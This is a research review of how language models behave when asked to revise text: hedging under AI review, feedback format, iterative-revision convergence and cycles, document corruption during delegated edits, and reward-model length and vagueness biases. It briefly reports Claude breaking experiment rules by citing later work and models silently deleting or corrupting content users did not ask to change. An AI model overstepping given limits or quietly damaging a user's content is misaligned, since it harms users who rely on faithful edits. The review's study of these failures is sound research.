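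The rules explain part of the effect in the review rounds. If a reviewer asks for more evidence and the writer isn't allowed to add any, the writer can only ignore the comment, weaken the claim or remove it. The same rules applied to Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't explain why the GPT models retracted so much more. In the later rounds, Claude sometimes broke the rules instead and cited work published after the paper.

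### What AI reviewers reward and human readers notice

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the polished paragraphs and the versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, without being told where either came from. They scored the versions that addressed concerns higher for all four writers tested. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score was 1.22 points higher for GPT-6-astra's paragraphs and 0.69 points higher for Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-6-astra's soundness score was 1.84 points higher.

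To find out how much the qualifications contributed, the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the qualifying words from 144 rewrites. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. The AI reviewers complained that the trimmed claims were too broad or that the paragraph didn't discuss limitations. The deletions also shortened the paragraphs by 17% to 23% on average, depending on the writer, and the scores fell further when Grok removed more words. Some of the drop could therefore come from lost length or content, but the score still fell by 0.41 in the third of cases where Grok removed the least.

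Four senior doctoral students read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 of the paragraphs, half of them polished and half revised to address a reviewer's concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the revised versions 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for effort than the polished ones. They also found the writers of the revised versions less certain, by almost a full point out of five. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications made the text more tiring but apparently didn't cause misunderstandings. The questions were easy, though, and might have missed some.

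The two groups disagree less than these results suggest, because they mostly answered different questions. A paragraph can match its claims to its evidence more closely and still be harder to read. The groups do disagree about clarity, since both AI reviewers gave higher clarity scores to the versions that the students found harder to read. With only four readers, that disagreement is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding about readers in general. Liao and colleagues advise against using AI review scores to choose revisions unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence.

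### Length, tone and layout of a comment

The requests in the defensive-writing study differ in what they ask for. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) instead tried to keep the criticism the same and change only its presentation. Seven small open models translated parliamentary sentences from English and German. One of the seven then scored each translation out of 100 and commented on it. A separate model rewrote the comment in a different tone, in a different layout, or with more or less supporting detail, and passed it to the original translator, which revised its work. Every version of the comment was supposed to keep the score, the main problem and the recommendation.

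In one example, the short version named two mistranslated phrases and recommended correcting them. The detailed version named the same phrases but also praised the opening, quoted the German and explained how each error changed the meaning. The table shows the revised translations' average scores on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, where 100 is best.

| What the translator received | Average quality |
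|---|---|
| Original translation, before revision | 83.46 |
| Comment as first written | 82.13 |
| Short comment | 83.30 |
| Detailed comment | 80.67 |
| Labelled sections | 83.69 |
| One paragraph of prose | 83.43 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |

Translations revised after short comments scored higher than those revised after detailed ones in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. The result held on a smaller sample scored with a second automatic measure, and in a test where the evaluators wrote the short or detailed comments themselves. But even after short comments, the revised translations scored slightly lower on average than the originals, so short comments were better only because they did less damage.

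The length of a comment doesn't seem to explain the result by itself, because within each group longer comments did no worse than shorter ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may make the translator try to fix several things at once, or that a short comment may look more like the instructions in a model's training data. A simpler possibility is that detailed comments gave translators more bad advice to follow, since the evaluators were small models with no correct translation to consult and were probably wrong some of the time. In a separate test on 2,700 examples, translators that tried again without any comment improved their work by 0.39 points.

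The results for tone and layout are weaker. The table compares averages from different sets of examples, and even a rewrite that stayed close to a comment's original wording lowered the score by 1.87 points on matched examples. That drop is larger than any difference the table shows between the original comments and the versions with a different tone or layout. On the second quality measure, comments with labelled sections did no better than the original comments. The negative versions also changed the substance of the criticism more often than the others, sometimes turning a quibble into a general condemnation.

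Even the short comments in this experiment identify the fault and recommend a remedy, so the study compares brief specific feedback with lengthy specific feedback and doesn't test vague feedback. It is also weak evidence about whether a comment's wording would make a model cut or expand an ordinary paragraph, since a faithful translation can't add or drop much. The results do suggest a caution for experiments on vagueness. If the vague comment is three words long and the specific one is a paragraph, the revisions may differ more because of the comments' detail or length than because of how clearly they identify the problem.

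### A specific comment compared with none

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of specificity. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), an early OpenAI model wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, and hired annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary. The model then revised the summaries, given either the annotator's comment or only an instruction to improve the summary.

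Human judges who ranked the versions preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had no comment and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer when judges checked whether the revision addressed the shortcoming the annotator had identified, which it did 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without.

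A model with no guidance could thus produce a better summary on average while usually missing what the annotator disliked most. Similarly, a user who knows what is wrong with a text but gives only vague feedback, such as "make this better", may get a revision that most people would prefer but that still has that fault.

The experiment used an old model, a version of GPT-3, so it can't indicate how often a current model would guess correctly. Even with the comment, the model missed the main point half the time. The summaries also had to stay very short, which limited how much a revision could add. When the model wrote five revisions of the same summary, judges preferred the longest to one chosen at random 65% of the time. This suggests that better summaries in this task often included more, though judges may also have favoured length for its own sake.

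In the planted-fault experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the weakest comment was close to "not quite right", but the researchers measured only whether models repaired one known fault. The ArgRewrite comparison of revisions with and without expert comments doesn't isolate the effect of specificity either, because adding a comment changed both the length and the content of the feedback.

None of these experiments tests whether a vague criticism such as "not quite right" makes a model more likely to add, cut or rewrite. Neither "polish it" nor "this isn't quite working" names a fault, but most people take the first as a request for small improvements to the language, while the second suggests that the writer has failed at something. If implied criticism makes a model look for weaknesses, the second comment might produce the hedging that requests to polish didn't. It could just as well lead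 to a complete rewrite, which is what Flower, Hayes and colleagues would expect from a human writer who knows there is a problem but can't diagnose it. To find out, researchers would need to give a model the same drafts with each kind of comment and with a specific criticism of similar length.

### How far developers want a model to read into a request

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally.

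Another of their examples is about programming but also applies to prose. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Likewise, an editor would polish a paragraph and mention separately that one of its claims looks too strong, leaving the decision to the author. The defensive-writing prompts ruled out such a comment by allowing only the revised paragraph in reply.

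OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misunderstanding a task as one way a model can end up pursuing the wrong goal. In its example, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes everything there. A model makes a milder version of the same mistake if it tidies a manager's paragraph about a library by removing the library's history when the manager wanted to keep it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions conflict, a model should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, but a vague request usually doesn't conflict with any other instruction. The main changes in the August 2026 update to the Model Spec, as listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern other subjects, such as teenagers' safety and false premises.

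Anthropic and OpenAI both use examples to warn against doing more than the user wanted, but the examples are less helpful about which direction a revision should take. The essay example works because the word "flow" identifies the kind of fault to look for. Asked to "make this better", a model could respect the same limit by trimming a few phrases or by adding a sentence of explanation, and the example offers no basis for choosing between them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They leave Claude to judge how often "make this better" is genuinely ambiguous.

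## What happens over repeated rounds of revision

When a user asks for another revision, the model starts from its own last version. Over several rounds, a small bias can build up, die out or turn into a cycle. GPT-5.5 almost stopped changing scientific abstracts after two or three rounds of the same request. But when models carried out a long series of varied edits, the documents kept getting worse, and even the three best models damaged about a quarter of the content.

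### Three paths from the same first round

Suppose a model cuts a 900-word report to 722 words, and the user asks it to improve the report again. If the model removes the same proportion every round, the report will be about 300 words long after five rounds and 100 after ten, counting the first cut. If the model only cuts padding and removed all of it in the first round, the report will stay at 722 words.

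The preferred-length formula gives a path between these two. Each round closes a fraction b of the remaining gap on the log scale, so after n rounds

ln(Lₙ/L∗) = (1 − b)ⁿ ln(L₀/L∗)

where L₀ is the original length, Lₙ is the length after n rounds and L∗ is the preferred length. With a b of 0.2 and a preferred length of 300 words, the gap starts at ln 3, or 1.099. Five rounds multiply it by 0.8⁵, or 0.328, which leaves a gap of 0.360 and a report of about 430 words.

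| Round | Same proportion cut every time | Pull toward 300 words | Padding removed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 722 | 722 | 722 |
| 2 | 580 | 606 | 722 |
| 3 | 466 | 527 | 722 |
| 5 | 300 | 430 | 722 |
| 10 | 100 | 338 | 722 |

The three models behave identically in the first round, so a study with one round and one long draft can't distinguish them. A short draft would help because, after five rounds, a 100-word email would grow to about 209 words under the pull but shrink to 33 under the constant cut.

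The same formula can also produce a cycle. If a model overcorrected so strongly that b was 2, it would cut the 900-word report to 100 words, then expand it to 900 again, and so on forever. None of the studies described here found this cycle in length, but one found a similar pattern in wording.

### Abstracts that soon stopped changing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, for ten rounds, using the same request each time. In each round, the model received only the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract with that request. They measured the change in each round by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

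The experiment ran once at temperature 0, where the model outputs its most probable next token, and once at the default temperature, which allows more randomness.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 100% | 94% |
| Average rounds before that happened | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Average change in the tenth round | 0.03% | 0.55% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 92% | 56% |

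At temperature 0, the first round changed 5.9% of the text on average. Every abstract then reached what Wu and colleagues call an exact fixed point, where the model returns the text unchanged. A deterministic model could never leave such a point, yet 8% of the abstracts changed again in the tenth round. Commercial models often aren't perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0, which probably explains these late changes.

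At the default temperature, the average change followed a simple curve:

Δₜ ≈ Ae^(−kt) + c

Here Δₜ is the change in round t, counting the first round as 0. A is the part of the first round's change that fades, k is how fast it fades, and c is the small change that continues in every round. The fitted values were 0.0585 for A, 0.923 for k and 0.0070 for c. Since e^(−0.923) is about 0.40, the fading part shrinks by about 60% each round. The curve gives changes of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds, then levels off at 0.7%.

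If b were 0.6 in the preferred-length formula, changes in log length would shrink at the same rate, so GPT-5.5 settled much faster than the model in the example above. But edit distance counts changes in every direction, and a text can settle without moving toward any particular length.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.5 shortens text when nobody asks it to, because the prompt asked for conciseness. Wu and colleagues used word counts to check that the abstracts had stabilized, but they don't report whether the abstracts had become shorter or longer. The prompt also told the model to keep a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, so the abstracts may have stabilized partly because the model followed these instructions. A user who says "still not right" after each round is instead asking for more changes, and we don't know whether the text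 would stabilize under that feedback.

Wu and colleagues repeated the temperature 0 test on 15 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use. GPT-5.5 changed slightly more of their text in the first round (7.6%) and took slightly longer to reach a fixed point (3.0 rounds). We would expect this if some of the 2025 authors had already polished their abstracts with a language model, though 15 abstracts are too few to establish it.

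It is less clear that the later rounds improved the abstracts. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts and rated the tenth best every time. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the originals to 4.2 after one round and 5.0 after ten. Most of that gain came when the text was hardly changing, so the scores may reflect a quirk of the judge more than a real improvement. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models gained almost nothing on a question-answering test from revising their own answers once, and that revising up to five times didn't increase the gain.

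The polishing rounds in the defensive-writing study by Liao and colleagues fit this pattern, since most of the shortening happened in the first round. But in the study's review-and-revise rounds, the paragraphs kept growing and losing claims. Each of those rounds began with a new list of weaknesses, which always gave the model more to change.

### Paraphrases that alternate

A model that has to change the text every time can end up alternating between two versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had older models, including GPT-4o, paraphrase the same text 15 times in a row, always starting from the latest version. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers had expected the models to keep producing new wordings, because even one sentence has a great many possible paraphrases.

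One sentence described the filibuster as a way to stop 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o mini had changed this to a "safeguard" against senators "dominating the minority". In the eighth round it used "protection" and "overpowering the minority" instead, and in the ninth it went back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

The researchers scored this tendency to alternate as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before it. Perfect alternation scores 1. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score can't prove a cycle. Comparing all pairs of versions shows one, because the even-numbered versions resembled each other more than they resembled the odd-numbered ones.

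Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by noting that if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, so going back to A is always an acceptable answer. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished paragraphs or translated them back and forth. GPT-5.5 may have settled on a single version of each abstract because its prompt allowed it to leave good sentences alone, though it is also a newer model.

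The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated among four models. The text also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, even when other models had written it. This suggests that different models move text toward similar phrasing. The procedure may have exaggerated the effect, though, because in each round the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

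Once a text is alternating, each round undoes much of the previous one, so on average the changes nearly cancel out. Any lean has already shifted the text before the alternation began. The filibuster sentence grew from 16 words to 20 in the first seven rounds and lost the slangy "steamrolling", but the next two rounds added only one more word. A researcher who compared only the fourteenth and fifteenth versions of a text could wrongly conclude that the model had no lean, because the text had already settled some distance from what its author wrote.

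*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models rewrote one another's text in a chain, and the text's toxicity, positivity and difficulty also each moved toward a stable level. This could happen if models had a preferred level of each quality, much like a preferred length. The result fits the finding that polishing made hostile messages calmer, though one round of polishing can't show where the calming would stop.

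### Varied edits keep doing damage

People who work on a document with a model over several days usually ask for different things each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on this kind of sequence of requests in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and computer code.

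Checking a long series of edits is hard without a correct answer for every step, so the researchers used edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one task, a model splits an organization's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference is an error. The model gets each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones.

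For each field, the researchers wrote software that extracts the meaningful parts of the documents and compares them. For a recipe, these are the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score substantially. The table shows the average score, where 100 means that the model recovered the original perfectly.

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
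|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 steps was about 50%. The damage accumulated more slowly than the first two steps would suggest. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of what remained with every two steps, its score after 20 steps would have been about 56, not 71.5. In a longer test, its score was just under 60 after 100 steps and still falling.

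Repetition explains part of the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the later steps reused earlier ones. In a separate test on one document set from each of 50 fields, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9 after 20 steps of varied edits but 87.1 when it repeated a single edit and its reversal. Like the abstracts, a document becomes fairly stable when it goes through the same operation repeatedly. A new kind of edit can damage parts that earlier edits left intact.

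Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test behind these figures as a stress test with little human checking, and notes that commercial products often add verification steps. Python code lost less than 1% on average in the same test. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and the score for OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that, so current models probably do less damage.

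DELEGATE-52 also leaves out requests such as "improve the writing style", because no instruction can exactly reverse them. It therefore doesn't test vague feedback, but it is useful here because it measures what happens to content that the user never asked to change.

### Deletion, corruption and rare large errors

Laban and colleagues separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. They counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries and treated any drop in the count as deletion. They attributed the rest of the lost score to corruption. For example, if a recipe starts with ten ingredients and comes back with nine, and its score is 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15.

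Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the degradation for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. In a separate analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller gap, with deletions making up 43% of the failures for GPT-4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

Neither analysis shows that the weaker models lean toward cutting, because the method doesn't subtract additions from deletions. Suppose a model drops one of ten entries from half of its documents and adds one to the other half. The average number of entries stays the same, but the method reports an average deletion of 5%. The count can also miss deletions. If a model drops one of ten entries and invents another, the total is still ten, and the method counts the whole loss as corruption.

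The shift from deletion to corruption makes length a less reliable warning sign. A user may notice that a page is missing from a ledger, but a wrong amount doesn't change the ledger's length.

Most of the average loss came from sudden, large drops rather than steady erosion. Single pairs of steps that lowered a document's score by at least ten points accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such drop. A directional bias should instead appear as a modest shift in the same direction across most documents, so the benchmark mainly measured occasional serious errors.

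Longer documents fared worse, and the gap grew with more steps. After two steps, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000. After 20 steps, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9.

### When a full rewrite erases the notes

The most extreme shortening occurred when a model updated its own notes. Some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes on what has worked and revise them after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied one such system on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps such as email. The model had to rewrite all of its notes at every update.

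| | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In one update, the model discarded more than 99% of the notes, and the agent then did worse than it would have with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

A gentle pull toward a preferred length can't produce a drop like this. The logarithm of the length ratio is about −5.0, so with a b of 0.2, the preferred length would have to be far less than one token. A constant tendency to cut doesn't explain the drop either, because the notes had grown to more than 18,000 tokens over the earlier steps. Perhaps the model treated the sixty-first update as a request for a summary. This single case shows that a full rewrite can fail this way, but not how often.

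Zhang and colleagues use a separate term, "brevity bias", for a tendency to end up with short, generic instructions. They cite earlier research on software that repeatedly improves prompts for writing program tests. The software produced nearly the same bland sentence each time, leaving out details that a particular program needed. This is closer to a directional bias, since the results kept moving the same way.

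To avoid collapse, they stop asking the model for full rewrites. They keep the notes as a list of items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call extracts lessons for the agent, and another turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds these to the list. Because the model doesn't rewrite the existing items, it can't accidentally drop them.

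The agent completed 63.7% of AppWorld's standard tasks without notes, 67.3% when the new system still rewrote its notes in full, and 76.2% with itemised updates. Most of the gain therefore depended on updating the notes item by item instead of rewriting them.

The itemised system merges items that mean nearly the same thing, and it removes old or unhelpful ones when the list reaches a maximum length. On a test of labelling financial documents, accuracy was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000. Shortening the notes did not reduce accuracy, as long as the system chose what to remove item by item.

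An editing program could treat prose the same way. The model would propose changes to particular sentences, and the program would apply them and copy everything else exactly. The model could still cut too much, but it would have to propose each cut, and the user could reject it.

Giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee that it will work like this. When Laban and colleagues let four OpenAI models read and write files and run code, all four finished with lower scores than without tools. GPT-4.1 mostly wrote out whole files and used code alone for only 10% of its edits, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4. With tools, GPT-4.1's score fell by about nine points and GPT-5.4's by about three.

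### Telling a lean from random loss or a word limit

A text can shrink over many rounds even if the model isn't biased toward shorter text. If a model accidentally drops each fact with a probability of 2% per round, only about 67% of the facts will remain after 20 rounds. These random losses accumulate because a model given only the latest version can't recover what an earlier round dropped. The model may still make the text longer by adding something else, as in the review-and-revise rounds.

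A model that sees only the current draft can return to a phrase from two rounds ago, because the phrase is a natural way to express what is still on the page, but it can't restore deleted content such as a date. In an ordinary chat, the earlier drafts usually remain in the conversation, so a model could check them and put the date back. Wu et al. and Laban et al. both withheld earlier versions, so their experiments are a better guide to automated systems and new sessions than to one long conversation.

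A word limit can also produce what looks like a directional bias. Suppose an agent starts with empty notes and must add 100 words after every task, but the notes can't exceed 500 words. The notes reach the limit after five tasks, and from then on the model has to cut 600 words to 500 each time. If it chooses what to cut at random, only about 16% of the original 500 words will survive ten more tasks. The model may have no tendency to shorten text, and it would have kept everything if the limit had been high enough.

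| Cause | What happens over repeated rounds | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lean toward cutting | Long and short drafts lose a similar share every round | Include short drafts, which should also shrink |
| Preferred length | Long drafts shrink, short ones grow, and the changes get smaller | Start from drafts on both sides of the suspected length |
| Random loss | Most rounds lose little and a few lose a lot | Rerun the same draft and see whether different passages disappear |
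| Word limit | The text grows freely, then stays at the limit | Raise the limit |

Several of these effects can occur at once. A model that tends to drop facts at random may also have a preferred length, and a limit on reply length may cut off the end of a long document. Wu and colleagues capped each reply at 700 tokens, which is more than a typical abstract needs, so the cap probably did not affect their results.

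An agent can give a wrong answer even when its notes have lost nothing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that disappears when a model rewrites its notes from information that is still there but hard to find among similar entries. It also treats separately the cases in which the agent uses an outdated value.

The test for the cause has two steps. First, the model gets the relevant entries from its own notes. If it now answers correctly, the fact was in the notes but the model had failed to find it. If the answer is still wrong, the model gets the relevant parts of the original conversations. A correct answer at that point means that the fact was missing from the notes or garbled in them. Another wrong answer means that the model can't use the information even when it has it.

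Zhu and colleagues also point out that an agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask later. A model revising a draft under vague feedback has a similar problem. In each round the model may drop a detail that matters, and later drafts contain fewer signs that the detail was ever there.

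## What preference training rewards

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-constant habit in a model. In 2023 and 2024 the clearest example was long answers. Several newer reward models penalize long answers, though others still favour lists, jargon and vague claims. Almost all of this evidence concerns fresh answers to questions rather than revisions. A few researchers have designed rewards for editing, and most of these rewards include some check that a revision keeps the original meaning.

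### From a mild preference to a habit

A reward model gives each output a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one leads by 1, its chance is about 73%.

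Suppose raters mainly care about quality but also like length a little, so every 100 words adds 0.3 to an answer's score. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher and wins about 65% of comparisons (σ(0.6)). The shorter answer's quality would have to be 0.6 higher for it to win half the time.

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. If longer answers won more often, rewarding length improves the fit, whether the raters liked the length itself or the extra information that came with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons.

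RLHF then trains the chatbot to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from those it started with. The best possible result has a simple form:

P(output after training) ∝ P(output before training) × e^(r/β)

If the chatbot was equally likely to write either of the two equally good answers before training, the probability of the longer answer after training is σ(0.6/β).

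| β | Probability of the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

With a β of 1, the chatbot writes the longer answer exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a β of 0.1, it almost always writes the longer answer, even though raters preferred it in fewer than two-thirds of comparisons. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the table shows the behavior that training pushes toward rather than what a particular model will do.

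The KL penalty limits total change but doesn't target any particular kind. In the example, switching from the longer answer half the time to the longer answer every time raises the average reward by 0.3. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07. The penalty works much better against outputs that the original model would almost never produce, such as gibberish that happens to score well.

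Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO treats β log(P after/P before) as an output's reward and fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the comparisons. If the comparisons favour length, the chatbot still learns to favour it, and the same amplification occurs at low β.

### Length in early RLHF and DPO

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of replies in which a model was prompted to write one better and one worse, so no person chose between them.

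| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the original model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

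To separate the effect of length from that of other features, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which probably explains why more of their gain came from other features.

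The last row of the table comes from a test that replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. The formula depends only on length, yet it produced almost the same win rates. Its value is highest at L, so it also sets an explicit preferred length, though for new answers rather than revisions.

This result is easy to overstate. Language models acted as the judges, and they may have had a length bias of their own. But length alone wasn't enough to win on WebGPT. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those answers averaged 141 tokens. The model trained with the length-only reward won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept this model from padding its answers with repetitive text, so it had to lengthen them by describing things more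 fully. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

Tripling the strength of the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but made almost no difference on the other two collections. Changing the preference data worked better on Stack. Training on a subset of comparisons in which longer and shorter answers won equally often produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF. Judges preferred these answers to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. At least on Stack, then, the preferences caused the growth, and reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself.

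Balancing the data didn't always help. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.62. The researchers found that reward models learned little from most comparisons. The models made confident predictions mainly where length was a good guide, but also in some cases where it led to the wrong answer. A 55.7% imbalance in the data can therefore become a much stronger bias in the reward model.

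*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found the same amplification without a reward model. In a collection of conversations from Anthropic, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In a collection of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a small model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β led to longer answers, as the formula above predicts.

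Their remedy subtracts a fixed amount, α, from the reward for every token. In DPO, this treats part of a longer answer's win as due to its length, so the chatbot learns less from that comparison and more from comparisons that a shorter answer won. The corrected models wrote answers only slightly longer than the original model's. When Park and colleagues compared models with similar average lengths, the correction raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by nearly 20% on the conversations and 15% on the summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

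Models trained with a length correction moved further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, than uncorrected models that wrote answers of the same length. A strict KL penalty and a length correction can both shorten answers, but the KL penalty also limits improvements unrelated to length.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Length is the easiest bias to measure, but raters can also favor other features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they had a model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because a model has rewritten both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

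Four reward models preferred the answer with the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time on average. They chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier answer in 60.1%. People liked lists too, so the reward models mostly agreed with them there. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, where the reward models went against the majority of the human judges in more than half of the pairs. One vague answer said that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the more specific version explained how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may be favored in training data because they are harder to disprove.

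All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons, so the researchers looked there for the source of these preferences. Among 2,500 of the comparisons, when only one answer had the feature in question, people chose the one with a list 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The figure for jargon is barely above chance, but the reward models favoured jargon much more strongly than people did.

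On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The test itself may explain some of that gap, since exaggerating one feature makes it conspicuous, and people may object to jargon they would tolerate in an ordinary answer. The reward models were also trained on comparisons in which several features varied together, so they couldn't have learned which one mattered.

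The researchers then added comparisons in which an answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the models' preference had been no stronger than people's. A correction can therefore overshoot, and this has also happened with length.

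### Reward models that penalize long answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a wordy correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

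None of the five models met this standard. The oldest, a DeBERTa model, was no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and seem to have gone too far. Preferring the shorter of two equally good answers might be reasonable, but these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

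Judges that aren't specialized reward models also vary in the length they prefer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of five AI judges favoured longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five nearly always chose a complete answer over one that had been cut short, so even Claude Sonnet 4 could detect missing content.

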